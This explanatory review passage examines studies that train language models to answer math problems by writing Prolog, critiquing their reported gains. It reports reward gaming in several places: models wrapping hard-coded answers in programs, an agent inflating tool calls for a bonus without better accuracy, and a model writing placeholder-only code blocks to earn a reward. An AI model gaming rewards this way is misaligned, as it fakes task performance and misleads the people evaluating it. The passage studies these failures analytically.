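Wrapping a prose answer in Prolog shows little sign of improving accuracy. On GSM8K's official test set, the basic-reward model trained on all 7,473 problems scored 75.28% with one try and 80.21% with up to 20 tries. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 79.1% for the 3-billion-parameter base model without Prolog. The comparison is loose, since Mellgren and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version and used different prompts.

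The paper's results on other subjects have a similar weakness. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-STEM and MMLU-Pro by writing a program that set X to the number of the chosen option, so the answer was hard-coded and Prolog only repeated the model's choice. The best scores were 58.13% and 30.67%, close to those of some 7-billion-parameter models. The paper takes this as evidence that Prolog can partly compensate for size, but the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 34.6% on MMLU-Pro without Prolog in the Qwen report, though again under different test conditions.

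### Letting Prolog do the arithmetic

A model that answers in prose has to do its own arithmetic, which an interpreter would do exactly. In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared three models with seven billion parameters after fine-tuning them to answer either in prose or in Prolog. On GSM8K, the models were 10.9 points more accurate on average when they wrote Prolog. On GSM-HARD, which replaces the numbers in those problems with large ones, the gap grew to 22.6 points. The benefit isn't specific to Prolog, since Llama-2 scored 55.1% on GSM8K when it wrote Python and at most 51.3% when it wrote Prolog.

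They also tried to teach the models that the order of facts and goals in these programs doesn't matter. For each program in the training set, they added one or two copies with the lines shuffled. Shuffling goals can break a program that uses `is`, but CLP(Q) equations can be stated before the values are known.

Llama-2's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 51.0% when the training data included two shuffled copies of each program, but much of this gain came from how the researchers chose which version of the model to test. They picked the version with the lowest loss on validation problems, and shuffled copies of those problems' programs were in the training set. When they removed those copies and chose by validation accuracy instead, accuracy was 47.9% without shuffling and 51.3% with it. The 51.3% is the best of three runs. Their average was 50.3%, which reduces the gain from 9.5 points to between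 2 and 3 points.

The loss was a poor guide because it measures how closely a program matches the reference text. A program with its lines in a different order from the reference can have a high loss and still give the right answer when run. A reward based on execution avoids this mismatch.

### Rewarding the use of suggested predicates

Answers to competition mathematics problems may need a special format. *Predicate-Guided Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen and Tam, 2025) presents a collection of Prolog solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The language model DeepSeek-V3 suggested predicates for each problem, such as one that solves quadratic equations. It then wrote a program from the problem, a worked solution in prose, the predicates and a list of answer forms such as `interval(1, 5)`. This gave matching answers for 6,100 of the 7,500 training problems.

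On 500 test problems, the full method scored 68.2%. It scored 41.6% without the suggested predicates and 26.3% without the list of answer forms, because the model then often defaulted to plain numbers. Telling the model how to write its answers therefore raised the score by about 42 points, although the list contained no mathematics that would help solve the problems.

Chen and Tam then used GRPO on the problems that DeepSeek-V3 had failed. They rewarded programs as follows:

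| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, predicates used properly | 2.0 |
| Right answer, minor fault such as an unused predicate | 1.9 |
| Wrong answer, but calls the suggested predicates correctly | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 0 |

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved an additional 9.7% of the collection, compared with 7.8% under a plain right-or-wrong reward. Together, DeepSeek-V3 and four smaller models covered 97.4%. These figures count training problems for which a model found a matching program, so they measure how well the method fills a dataset. The paper doesn't test the rewarded models on new problems.

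GRPO can magnify both the 0.1 deduction for an unused predicate and the small penalty for a Prolog timeout. If one of four correct programs has an unused predicate, it gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as one wrong program among three correct ones would get under a binary reward. This could help explain why outputs became shorter with the new reward but stayed about the same length with the binary one.

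Right answers still sometimes came from wrong logic. Chen and Tam checked 100 programs from the GRPO-trained Qwen model by hand and found sound mathematics in 90. One of the other 10 was meant to find the largest k for which 2004ᵏ divides 2004!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 2004. This requires checking every prime factor of 2004 (2² × 3 × 167). The program checked only 167 and returned 12, which happens to be correct. If the problem used 48ᵏ and 48! instead, checking only the largest prime factor of 48 (2⁴ × 3) would give 22, but the correct answer is 11.

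### Learning to write programs that run

*NeuroProlog* (Zunjare and Hsiao, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. It added 200 mathematical concepts, written as Prolog rules, to a training set of about 7,800 word problems paired with programs. The models could make up to three repairs when a program failed. As described, the method also allows a repair when the answer is wrong, which would use the stored answer during the test. However, the largest model's averages of 1.07 and 1.11 attempts are too low for this to have happened routinely.

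The table shows the GSM8K results before and after training. The last column is the share of problems answered correctly divided by the share with a program that ran.

| Model | Ran | Correct | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 97.0% → 99.3% | 80.3% → 85.5% | 83% → 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% → 93.0% | 84.9% → 88.3% | 94% → 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% → 77.1% | 66.8% → 64.5% | 92% → 84% |
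| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% → 57.9% | 21.5% → 27.1% | 32% → 47% |

After training, nearly all of the largest model's programs ran, but about one in seven still gave a wrong answer. The model improved both because it wrote better programs and because fewer of them failed to run. The smallest model also wrote better programs, though fewer of them ran.

Qwen3-8B learned the syntax but became less accurate. Its share of programs that ran on the first attempt rose from 7.7% to 69.8%, while its success at repairing failed programs fell from 70.7% to 24.1%. Most of its remaining errors were in syntax before training, but afterwards most were type errors, such as doing arithmetic on something that isn't a number. On 239 harder problems from MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 31.0% to 21.3%. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.5 points on those problems, or about two to six problems each.

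### Syntax, modelling or a wrapper

Models can learn to produce a format without learning to use it well. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave a computer-use agent a bonus for calling software tools instead of clicking through screens. The agent's use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but its accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks stayed the same. Nearly all the calls ran, yet none of its 23 attempts at one kind of find-and-replace did what the task required. *DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model given a bonus for writing code ended up writing one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

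Learning a format can also look like better reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its rewards were random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the gains mostly restored the accuracy the model already had when tested without the prompt template. The untrained model had done badly partly because of the template, much as a change of notation ruined some planning models' results in particular domains.

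The Prolog experiments fit this pattern when the model can already solve the problem in prose and the reward checks only the result. A short program that wraps the answer then earns the reward with the least risk of a programming error. Rewarding structure can produce fuller programs. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning suggests that some of these model their problems correctly, but neither the structure score nor a matching answer shows which ones.

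A declarative format makes a better test possible, because a script can find each number and change it. In Walter's program, changing `hours_per_day` from 4 to 6 should raise the answer from 75 to 112.50. `C = 10` allows no such change, and the test would expose the padded pens program because the 7 in its facts isn't in the problem. The reference programs for GSM8K could supply the new correct answers, but the script would have to match each fact in the model's program to one in the reference program. That is awkward in Walter's problem, where the working days and hourly wage are both 5.
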